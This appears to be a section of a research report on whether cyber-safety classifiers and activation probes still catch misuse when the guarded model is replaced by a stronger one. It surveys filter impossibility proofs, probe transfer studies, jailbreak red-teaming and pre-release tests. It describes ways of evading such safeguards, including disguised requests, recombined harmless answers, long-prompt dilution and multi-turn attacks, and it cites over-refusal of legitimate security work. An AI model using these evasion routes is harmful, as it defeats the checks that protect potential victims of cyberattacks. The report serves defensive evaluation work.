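The results so far assume that requests are drawn at random from a fixed source, but attackers study a classifier and look for requests it gets wrong. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer can always build an efficient filter that stops such attackers.

There is a mathematical proof that prompt filters cannot protect every language model. For any sufficiently varied collection of harmless prompts, there is some language model for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot access the model's internals while in use. It also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

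Their result for filters on replies covers even filters that use more computing time than the model, but it applies only when harm is hard to judge from the reply itself. They note that a reply filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that effective filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's own and access to its internals.

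Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, reached similar conclusions from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. A filter that has to judge code by its behaviour faces this problem. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. They argue that the difficulty persists in practice, as it does for antivirus software, which has to judge programs whose writers are trying to hide what they do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) extends this kind of argument to AI agents. A language model alone is a finite system, but tools and external memory make what it can compute practically unlimited.

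Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, for texts of limited length, a filter that sees only the model's reply must allow everything or block everything if the model can disguise any forbidden answer as a permitted one that the user still understands. They also showed that several answers, each acceptable alone, can cause harm if a user knows how to combine them.

The assumptions behind these results become more realistic as models improve. If a text classifier stays the same while the model behind it grows, the gap that Ball and colleagues describe widens. Glukhov and colleagues assumed a model that follows complicated instructions accurately. They conceded that the models of 2023 often made mistakes, but a stronger model makes fewer. To the extent that these results matter in practice, they predict that an unchanged text classifier will become easier to defeat with each successor, which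 counts against the strong reading.

### Whether real attackers can use the gap

The prompt theorem of Ball and colleagues shows only that some model exists which a weaker filter cannot protect. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reported their work more broadly, as applying to any filter-based system. Ball and colleagues defend relying on one counterexample by arguing that an outside body's filter should work for every model. That is a good argument about a regulator that has to filter models it cannot inspect, but it is less persuasive for Anthropic, which needs a classifier for Fable 5 in particular and can inspect that model fully.

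The theorems also concern the worst case, whereas recall is an average over the harmful requests people actually send. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of ordinary harmful requests and none that use a certain disguise. The overall miss rate is about 1.1% if one harmful request in a thousand uses the disguise, and about 6% if one in twenty does. Which is more likely can't be derived from the theorems, since it depends on how many attackers know the disguise and whether it spreads.

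Quanta Magazine described follow-up work, inspired by the theory, in which researchers exploited the gap to obtain forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots. This suggests that the theorems matter in practice, but showing that an attack can succeed does not measure a classifier's recall. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that harmful output fell as filters used more computing power but levelled off above zero. They judged harm largely by keywords, so this is weak evidence that more computing power cannot eliminate harmful output.

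The theorem is about filters that use far less computing power than the model and have no access to its activations. Fable 5's safeguards meet the first condition if they are as light as the weapons classifiers they were modelled on. They do not meet the second, because their first stage is a probe that reads the model's activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that, in practice, external guards miss a rich source of evidence because they have no access to what happens inside the model. To carry out a disguised request, the model has to work out what the request means, and its activations may contain traces of that. Experiments would have to show whether a simple probe can detect those traces. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse methods that read activations, and warned that it could be hard to guarantee that such methods work reliably.

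The strict result on replies does not apply to a classifier that reads the prompt and the reply together, as the one on Fable 5 appears to do. Users can still get around such a classifier by combining answers that are each acceptable on their own, but they have to know how the pieces fit together. Someone who knows this is already fairly skilled and gains less than a beginner would from a complete answer. A very capable model could still save an expert a lot of time on each piece.

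Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat harmful output as a computer security problem, using measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Anthropic's description of its safeguards is consistent with this, listing access controls, safety training for the model and offline monitoring alongside classifiers. Offline monitoring can catch some misuse after it happens.

### Why detection might carry over

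Many harmful requests reveal their purpose whichever model receives them. The labels for prohibited uses such as ransomware don't depend on the model, and people probably describe these tasks to a new model in much the same way, so the best joint error in the bound should be small. Ben-David and colleagues expected a small joint error for product reviews too, because one classifier that recognised every positive and negative word would work for all products. An old classifier should do best on prohibited uses, provided users state their aim openly. It has much less evidence when someone conceals their aim or asks for a task that a hired security tester might also request.

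Classifiers that read replies also have the advantage of seeing what the model produced. Recognising finished malware is usually easier than writing it, so a small classifier can sometimes check a much larger model's work. Better replies may make detection easier, because the purpose of working attack code is clearer than that of a broken fragment. The result on reply filters by Ball and colleagues does not rule this out where harm is easy to recognise. The result is more worrying for replies that describe newly discovered software flaws. These may read like ordinary bug reports, and their danger depends on how hard the flaw was to find.

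A wide safety margin can make up for some outdated labels. Suppose users send 200 requests to find software flaws, all low-risk on the old model, and 40 of them become high-risk on the successor. A classifier that allows the whole category misses all 40, while one that blocks 70% of the category as a precaution catches about 28. This doesn't require determining which flaws other models could find, but it also blocks about 112 of the 160 requests that are still low-risk. Fable 5's safety margin works in much the same way.

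Developers can also build classifiers from newer models, as Anthropic did for its weapons safeguards, so that the classifier doesn't have to fall further behind the model it guards. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), which studied classifiers that take a model's internal representations as input, recommends retraining safety classifiers with every model update. Rebuilding the classifier addresses much of the worry about a widening gap, but it supports only the weak reading, because the classifier guarding the new model is no longer the one developers tested on the old model.

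## Laboratory studies of detectors outside their training data

Learning theory identifies the changes that should make a classifier worse, but experiments are needed to measure how much worse. Some researchers keep the model fixed and give its detector unfamiliar requests, while others keep the detector and change the model. The most relevant study of the first kind comes from Google DeepMind and deals with cyber requests.

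### Short training prompts and long test prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built activation probes to flag offensive cyber requests to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, all short except for 41 multi-turn conversations. They chose each probe's threshold using a second set of prompts and tested the probes on a third, which differed from both and included very long prompts made up mostly of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

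The table shows how some of the designs did. The last column gives false positives and the others give misses.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Automated red-teaming attacks missed | Long harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
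| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 1.7% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

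The first two probes failed on long prompts because they average over the whole text. A harmful passage of 50 tokens makes up 5% of a 1,000-token prompt but less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token one, so it hardly changes the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh the few harmful ones.

The rolling-window probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, so a long prompt doesn't dilute a harmful passage. AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for improving computer programs, tried about 2,500 designs and found another that worked. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also blocked 44% of the harmless long prompts, because a long prompt contains many harmless tokens that might score high by accident. Adding long prompts to the training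 data also solved the dilution problem, at 22 times the training cost.

A test on data similar to the training data would not have revealed the ordinary attention probe's weakness on long attacks. It missed 10.0% of short attacks and the rolling-window probe missed 8.6%, a much smaller difference than on long attacks. In a separate comparison on public datasets, where the training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as the best new designs.

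Three probes with better designs coped with long prompts at a tolerable false positive rate, but they still missed 26% to 32% of the multi-turn attacks and 28% to 42% of the attacks generated by automated red-teaming.

Moving from short to long prompts resembles part of the change from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, because Fable 5 probably attracts longer tasks. But Kramár and colleagues used the same guarded model throughout and applied their probes only to what users wrote, so the study doesn't cover how activations or replies change from one model to the next.

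### Combining a probe with a language model

A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide alone when its score was clearly low or high, and passed the uncertain prompts to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors overall than either part alone, and cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

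Their measure of overall error weights a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. A developer that gave misses more weight might prefer a different probe.

As on Fable 5, the language model can't correct a miss if the probe doesn't pass the input on to it. Combining the two therefore helps after a distribution shift only if the probe is uncertain about the shifted inputs.

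### Weapons classifiers under attack

Anthropic's two papers on its weapons classifiers test a different kind of shift, in which people search for inputs that the training data did not cover. Neither paper deals with cyber requests. For the 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic trained a prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used it to guard the same model and invited 405 people to attack it. Participants spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of behaviours. None of the 113 reports met the standard for success, which was to get answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so some of its strength came from refusing more than any real product could.

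A later version guarded an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic tested it with automated attacks on chemical-weapons questions, including techniques left out of the training data. The guarded model refused over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers, and refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. So a small text classifier can protect a larger model, at least against automated attacks.

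The same paper compares classifiers of five sizes. At a fixed false positive rate, larger classifiers caught more attacks. Among classifiers that read prompts, the larger ones' performance also dropped less on unfamiliar attacks. The Gemini study only partly supports this. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest language model tested, missed 55% of long attacks while Flash missed 6%, although the two were within three percentage points of each other on short attacks. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13% of long attacks, but it also blocked fewer harmless security questions, so it may have missed more than Flash because it was less strict.

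Cunningham and colleagues later put four successive designs through similar red-teaming. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack got more than five of the eight target questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Guarded model | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Compute, first design = 100 |
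|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both together | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a text classifier combined with the probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the last design and found no universal jailbreak. They found about 5 vulnerabilities per million queries, compared with about 19 for the first design, but the counts are small. If the last design had been as weak as the first, they would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The steep fall in compute is much more certain than the gain in robustness.

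These results are weak evidence about whether a classifier still works on a new model, because the classifiers changed whenever the guarded model did. The grading also depends on the model, because an answer counts only if it has at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. A stronger model gives more detail, so an answer that falls short of this standard could still be more useful to an attacker than a full answer from a weaker model. The harm from answers that get through could also rise between models even if the vulnerability rate stayed the same.

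Cunningham and colleagues also tested probes on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts by red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. A probe reading every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more. This is good evidence that a probe can work against new attackers, but the probes were again tested on the same model they were trained on.

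### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Several companies publish guard models, text classifiers that anyone can place in front of a language model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares them on public benchmarks and on 145 newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public benchmarks, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new prompts. With only 145 prompts, the 33.8% figure is uncertain by about eight points either way, which is far too little to explain the drop. The new prompts were also less openly harmful than the public ones, so the drop reflects their difficulty as well as their novelty.

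*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall, measured by F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful). A small detector, protectai-v2, scored 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen, so it caught none of the harmful ones. The perfect score probably came from memorising the public examples. The 200 unseen prompts may also include kinds that the detector was never meant to flag, so the result is a poor guide to how far a well-built classifier's score would fall.

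Both comparisons change only the prompts, so neither shows how well an old guard model would judge a newer model's replies.

#### When attackers and defenders use the same words

Dual use makes errors on cyber requests especially likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The prompts were legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. Models were more likely to refuse when prompts contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and when users said they had permission.

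Those refusals came from the models' own training, but classifiers can make the same mistake. The rolling-window Gemini probe blocked 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. A frozen classifier could therefore keep a low false positive rate on general traffic while blocking more harmless requests from the security workers who most need the model.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes benchmarks that label every prompt either safe or unsafe. Security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious examples and looked for features that would distinguish the three categories. They then searched for pairs of prompts that had the same features but deserved different treatment, and refined the features. A test of whether a classifier transfers to a new model would also need these three labels,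 because a developer with a safety margin blocks many dual-use prompts on purpose, and a two-way label would count those blocks as either successes or errors.

### Probes kept after the model changes

Other studies come closer to the strong reading by freezing a probe and replacing the model it monitors. They usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, not on the threshold for blocking them, so a probe can keep its AUC while blocking far fewer harmful requests.

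In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then tested them, unchanged, after twelve kinds of update to the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, did so in 43% to 54%. Across all the updates, probes for harmful requests lost a median of 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate.

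Duan recovered most of the lost performance by retraining the probes on the updated model, so the information was still in the activations but in a different direction. He also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through both models and learns to convert the new activations into the old ones, so that the frozen probe can be used on them. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering half the lost AUC or bringing it above 0.70.

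#### What happens to the threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim ran 18 tests on public models. They set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then applied both the probe and the threshold unchanged to the new one. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, recall, the share of harmful prompts flagged, fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

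The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.973. The new model gave lower scores to both harmful and harmless prompts, so fewer of each reached the old threshold. A developer checking only AUC would have missed this shift, and user complaints would have nearly stopped.

Recall held up better in the other three upgrades from one released chat model to the next. It rose from 77% to 84% on Llama, fell from 74% to 70% on Qwen and stayed near 73% on Phi. In most of the tests where a base model was turned into a chat model, the probe instead blocked too much, with false positives rising from 1.0% to 15.1% in the worst case. A developer can't assume that a frozen threshold will fail in the safer direction.

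This kind of failure is easy to detect and repair. Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate by scoring stored harmless prompts on the updated model. Across the layers they examined in the first set of tests, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, while rules based on AUC flagged 2%. Choosing a new threshold from the same kind of prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine tests in that set. However, the stored prompts have to be free of harmful ones. When 1% of them were actually harmful prompts with very high scores, the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful requests.

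The threshold also still needs to be checked after Duan's repair. Shire and Kim tried a similar conversion of activations and found that it preserved the ranking. But with one way of fitting the conversion, the false positive rate was still too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test.

#### Why the studies disagree about ranking

Fine-tuning often damaged the ranking in Duan's tests but barely changed it in Shire and Kim's. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) also found that the ranking was largely preserved. Tsatsos moved probes from four base models to chat versions and to reasoning models trained on a stronger model's outputs. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by at most 0.053, and the largest changes were improvements.

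The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement. Duan counted results from six fixed layers, regardless of how well the probe worked on each, while the other two studies first picked a layer where it worked well. The task also matters. Duan's probe for XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, had large drops in only 8% of cases, and Tsatsos trained on the same set.

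A stable ranking still doesn't make a probe ready to use. On a second set of prompts, the probes that Tsatsos tested flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes were partly reacting to alarming words, which would be a serious weakness in cybersecurity work.

All three studies used open models that kept the same size and architecture through the update. The reasoning models are the closest example of a gain in capability, because they learned from a stronger model. None of the probes was specific to cyber requests. A Mythos-class model also differs from an Opus model by much more than a round of fine-tuning.

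### Moving a probe through a learned map

A probe trained on one model usually fails on another model that was trained separately. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer. Probes moved directly from one model to the other averaged an AUC of 0.48 on trivia tasks, slightly worse than guessing, while probes used on the model they were trained on averaged 0.97.

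The same work gets around the problem by giving the probe a measure of how similar each activation pattern is to the patterns that 300 fixed reference examples produce in the same model, instead of the raw activations. The reference examples give both models a common set of coordinates, and the average AUC after moving the probe between models rose to 0.94.

Another method learns a map between the two models from texts that both have read. Suppose M and c are a matrix and an offset that turn the new model's activations into approximate versions of the old model's:

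old activations ≈ M·h + c

Here h is the list of the new model's activations. Putting this into the old probe, with weights w and fixed number b, gives the total that the probe turns into a score:

w·(M·h + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

The result is an ordinary probe for the new model, with Mᵀw as its weights (Mᵀ is M with rows and columns swapped). M doesn't have to be square, so the two models can have different numbers of activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this rule and states the main condition for it, which is that both models must encode the concept along directions that the map matches up.

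*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports successfully transferring a probe from a smaller model to a larger one, which is the direction that matters here. The probe came from a model with 70 million parameters and was about as accurate on a model with 160 million as a probe trained on that larger model. Both models are tiny by current standards. *PRISM* (2026) also maps from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, and it fits the map using only harmless inputs, but it transfers directions for changing a model's behaviour instead of probes for detecting harm.

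The matching condition could be a serious obstacle on a much stronger model. If Fable 5's activations differ between exploits that work and exploits that fail, but Opus 4.7's don't, mapping Fable 5's activations back to Opus 4.7's would erase the difference. A probe refitted on Fable 5 could use that difference, and refitting takes so little compute that a developer with labelled exchanges has little reason to rely on a map, except perhaps as a temporary measure.

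### Malware detectors over time

Researchers have studied malware detectors for much longer, and these also face opponents who change their methods. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) examined why published detectors for malicious Android apps had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. They tested three detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years and identified two common errors in earlier experiments.

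One error was to ignore time when dividing the apps into training and test sets, so a detector could learn from apps newer than those it was tested on, which is impossible in real use. An evaluation of cyber classifiers would have the same flaw if traffic from Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 were mixed at random across the two sets. To measure transfer, the developer has to train only on data from before the new model and test only on data from after it.

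The other error was testing on an unrealistic mix of examples. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If half the test examples are harmful, its F1 score is 0.94. If 1% are harmful, its F1 score falls to 0.62, because most of the examples it flags are now harmless. The score falls even though the detector is the same, so a lower F1 score on a successor model could reflect a different mix of traffic rather than a decline in detection.

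Regular retraining reduces the effect of time on malware detectors, but the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), concludes that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over the years.

The analogy between malware detectors and AI classifiers fails in several ways. Attackers can change their malware at any time, whereas an AI developer decides when to release its next model and can test the classifier on that model's replies first. A malware detector also doesn't guard a model whose activations can shift. These differences mostly favour the AI developer. However, the right label for a cyber request can change with the model, whereas a malicious app stays malicious.

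### A frozen cyber classifier on a stronger model

A search of papers published up to November 2026 found no study that freezes a cyber classifier, moves it to a more capable model and measures the change in both error rates. One may exist, and developers may have run such tests privately. Shire and Kim come closest in method, but their probes detect general harm and their models stay the same size. Kramár and colleagues study cybersecurity requests, but only on a single model. The published experiments give good reason to refit a probe and reset its threshold after every model update. A text classifier can run unchanged beside a stronger model, but the experiments do not measure how much recall it loses.

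## Tests before release

The closest published evidence on how well cyber classifiers work on a stronger model comes from tests that Anthropic and outside organisations ran on each new model before its release. Anthropic reports these tests in the model's system card. In some, the model attempts a fixed set of cyber tasks and the testers count how often the safeguards intervene. In others, known as red-teaming, people or AI systems try, with permission, to defeat the safeguards.

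A test isolates the effect of switching to a new model if everything else that affects detection stays the same, such as the training data, blocking rules, threshold and tasks. Anthropic ran its tests to decide whether a particular model was safe to release with the safeguards it had at the time, so most of the figures describe a model and its safeguards together.

### Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench

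ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit, where a turn is one message or tool use. Anthropic ran the test ten times for each flaw, and in half of the runs the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 runs.

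Three misses in 410 runs is a miss rate of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 2.1%. That interval assumes the runs are independent, but each flaw was tested in ten runs. If all ten runs on a flaw always had the same result, the test would amount to only 41 observations, and even zero misses in 41 observations would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 8.6%. The real uncertainty lies between these two cases.

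A run that the safeguards missed may not have been a successful attack. Without safeguards, the same model completed an exploit in 132 of 410 runs, so if the three missed runs were typical, about one of them would have produced a working exploit. They may not be typical, though. If the model stopped early in those runs, the classifiers had little to detect and an attacker would have gained little.

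Nobody tries to hide the benchmark's aim from the classifiers, so the result is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards recognise undisguised exploit development against one kind of target. It can't show whether detection carried over from Opus 4.7, because it covers one set of safeguards on one model. To measure that, Anthropic would have to score the same runs with a classifier built for Opus 4.7.

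#### Work done before the flag

Flags came after an average of 27 turns, or 9% of the turns allowed. ExploitBench awards points for 16 milestones, from reaching the vulnerable code and reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. By turn 27, a capable model could have passed some of the early milestones. The average also doesn't show how much the timing varied. If half the flags came at turn 4 and half at turn 50, the average would still be 27, but the model would have far more time to work in the runs flagged at turn 50.

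Flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8. Because Fable 5's cyber requests were consistently flagged, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives attackers no uplift over it. Anthropic therefore did not report separate cyber scores for Fable 5. Its conclusion would follow if every flag came on the first turn. But after the stronger model has done 27 turns of work, Opus 4.8 might start from a better position than it could have reached alone, provided its own safeguards let it continue. Anthropic could check this by reporting which milestones Fable 5 had passed when the flag came.

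Safeguards that flag late may also work less well on a stronger model, because it may need fewer turns to finish a task. If the chance of a flag were the same at every turn, an average of 27 turns to the first flag would imply a chance of about 3.7% per turn. With the same classifier, a model that needed 60 turns would finish without being flagged about 10% of the time, while a successor that needed only 15 would do so about 57% of the time.

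But the chance of a flag probably isn't constant from turn to turn. 10a Labs, one of the companies Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces of it had appeared together. If the flag depends on how far the attack has progressed, a faster model would trigger it after fewer turns and gain no advantage. Recording the turn and the milestone at each flag, on two models that work at different speeds, would show whether flags depend more on the number of turns or on the attack's progress.

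### Fixed tests on later models

According to the system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic scales a model's safeguards to its abilities and to the help it could give attackers beyond what other widely used models and tools offer. The company set Sonnet 5's safeguards at a similar level to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If two models have different block rates, part of the difference may therefore be intentional.

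With its default safeguards on, Sonnet 5 scored zero on CyberGym, the Firefox exploit test, and OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software. With the safeguards off, it reproduced 52.7% of the CyberGym flaws, so lack of skill does not explain its zero on that test.

For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic later divided requests to find software flaws into two sets, one for source code, which programmers write, and one for compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic treats searches in binaries as more suspicious because attackers often have no source code. Sonnet 5's safeguards did not catch every harmful binary request, despite the three earlier zeros.

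Policy may account for much of this gap. Sonnet 5's rules, like those for Opus 4.8, allow searching for vulnerabilities by default, but the binary test used stricter rules that Anthropic adopted for later models. A low score can therefore mean that the classifier failed to recognise a request, or that it recognised the request and let it through as instructed. A transfer test has to separate these cases, for example by recording the category the classifier assigned as well as whether it blocked the request.

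#### Reusing the Fable classifier on Opus 5

Anthropic reused Fable 5's classifier for Opus 5, released in July. The only deliberate change was to stop blocking searches for flaws in source code, so that programmers could check their own work. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on Opus 5 caught nearly the same share of harmful requests as those on Fable 5, and a far larger share than those on earlier models outside the Fable line.

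This is more informative about transfer than comparing two unrelated systems would be, because much of the classifier stayed the same while the guarded model changed. It suggests that a system built for one model can protect another with little loss of recall. But Opus 5 was slightly worse than the model behind Fable 5 at finding flaws and clearly weaker at writing exploits, so this was an easier test than the step from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.

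The change in policy also led Opus 5 to block slightly fewer of the searches of binaries than Fable 5, even though Anthropic intended to keep blocking them. Requests about source code and binaries can look alike, so a classifier that learns to allow one may also allow some of the other. A modest drop in recall on a new model can therefore come from a rule change as well as from the model.

#### A saturated test on Fable 5.1

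By September, Anthropic's main coverage test had become too easy to distinguish a very good classifier from a slightly better one. The test measures recall on examples from every harmful category, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" it. The test can still reveal a large failure. But if it had 200 examples, a classifier that caught all of them could still have a true miss rate of up to 1.8%, and one with a tenth of that rate could get the same perfect score.

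A second limitation of the comparison with earlier models is that Anthropic scored each model with that model's own safeguards. If the safeguards on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both catch nearly everything, the old detection may have carried over, or Anthropic may have repaired it during development. To tell which, Anthropic would have to run Fable 5's classifier and settings on Fable 5.1 and report that score beside the score for the finished safeguards.

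The separate tests on finding flaws are biased because Anthropic drew the examples from real traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, then had a language model grade the exchanges. Anything the probes missed never entered the sample. If the probes flagged 900 of 1,000 harmful searches, a classifier that caught all 900 would score 100%, even if it missed the other 100. The size of the bias depends on how similar the monitoring probes are to the blocking system, since two probes trained on similar data would probably miss many of the same requests.

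#### Old traffic as a test of false positives

To measure Fable 5.1's false positives, Anthropic used a sample of cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A language model selected the sessions of purely defensive work, such as writing secure code or responding to a break-in. Anthropic had used the same kind of sample for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

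Anthropic collected conversations on Opus 4.7 and used them to evaluate the safeguards on a Mythos-class model, which is direct evidence for the weak reading of the April plan. Testing several models on the same conversations also makes the comparison fairer, because differences in traffic can't affect the block rates.

The sample is less useful for predicting how many harmless requests the classifiers will block on Fable 5.1 in practice. Security teams may bring harder work to the stronger model, such as testing whether a complicated flaw is exploitable, which looks more like an attack than routine patching does. Defenders who were repeatedly blocked on Opus 4.7 may also have stopped asking, which would leave the most difficult harmless requests out of the sample. Both effects would make the measured false positive rate too low.

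Anthropic acknowledged that it had again chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because the newer model was more skilled at cyber tasks. Fable 5.1's higher block rate on defensive work therefore doesn't show that its classifier was worse at telling attack from defence.

Fable 5.1's first stage may also have had an easier task than Fable 5's. Anthropic says the Fable 5 probe escalated traffic it flagged as suspicious, whereas the Fable 5.1 probe escalated traffic it flagged as related to cybersecurity. If the design changed and not just the wording, the newer probe only has to detect the topic, and the text classifier judges whether the request is harmful. A topic should be easier to detect on a new model than harmful intent, so this design might be more likely to keep working when the model changes. It would also send more harmless conversations to the second stage and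 use more computing power.

### An automated attacker

Fixed tests leave out people who adapt when a classifier blocks them. To test for this, Anthropic ran its automated red-teamer, based on Opus 4.7, against several models with their default safeguards. The red-teamer had up to 400 turns to get the target model to finish a cyber task, and it could try again after a block.

| Target model | Tasks completed under attack |
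|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 73% |
| Opus 4.8 | 57% |
| Fable 5 | 5% |

Anthropic also ran the attacker against Opus 4.6, which it confirmed had no blocking cyber safeguards, and the attacker again completed most tasks. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually, but not always, complete, so the success rate would have been somewhat below 100% even without blocks. The attacker completed 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, so the blocks seem to have stopped only a minority of the tasks it could otherwise have finished.

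The strong reading is therefore a less attractive goal. Even if the Opus 4.7 safeguards had performed exactly as well on Fable 5, the same attacker would still have completed most of the tasks, so Anthropic needed a much stronger system for the new model.

The results also show that a fixed benchmark predicts little about how well safeguards will stop a determined attacker. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 solved 1.0% of CyberGym's tasks, but the automated attacker completed 57% of a different set of tasks on the same model. The different tasks mean the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter. The 407 flags in 410 ExploitBench runs may also overstate how well Fable 5's safeguards resist someone trying to avoid them.

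The fall from 57% to 5% is the clearest published sign that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger, but it can't be attributed solely to the classifier's ability to recognise attacks. Fable 5 also blocked a wider range of dual-use work, including some tasks that Opus 4.8 was allowed to help with. In addition, Anthropic recorded whether the task succeeded, which a refusal by the model itself can prevent just as a block can. Anthropic regards the remaining 5% as a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

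The attacker was weaker than the model it attacked. This is reasonable for estimating what a person using an older model could do, but criminals can also use newer models to plan their attempts. A stronger attacker might complete more than 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, and Anthropic would have to repeat the test with one to find out.

#### The revised version

Anthropic later changed this test for Fable 5.1. It removed two tasks that no longer worked in its more secure test environment, added seven others and upgraded the grader that looks for false successes. It also ran the test eight times per model to reduce the effect of chance. These changes improve the test, but they mean the new scores can't be compared directly with the earlier scores of 73%, 57% and 5%.

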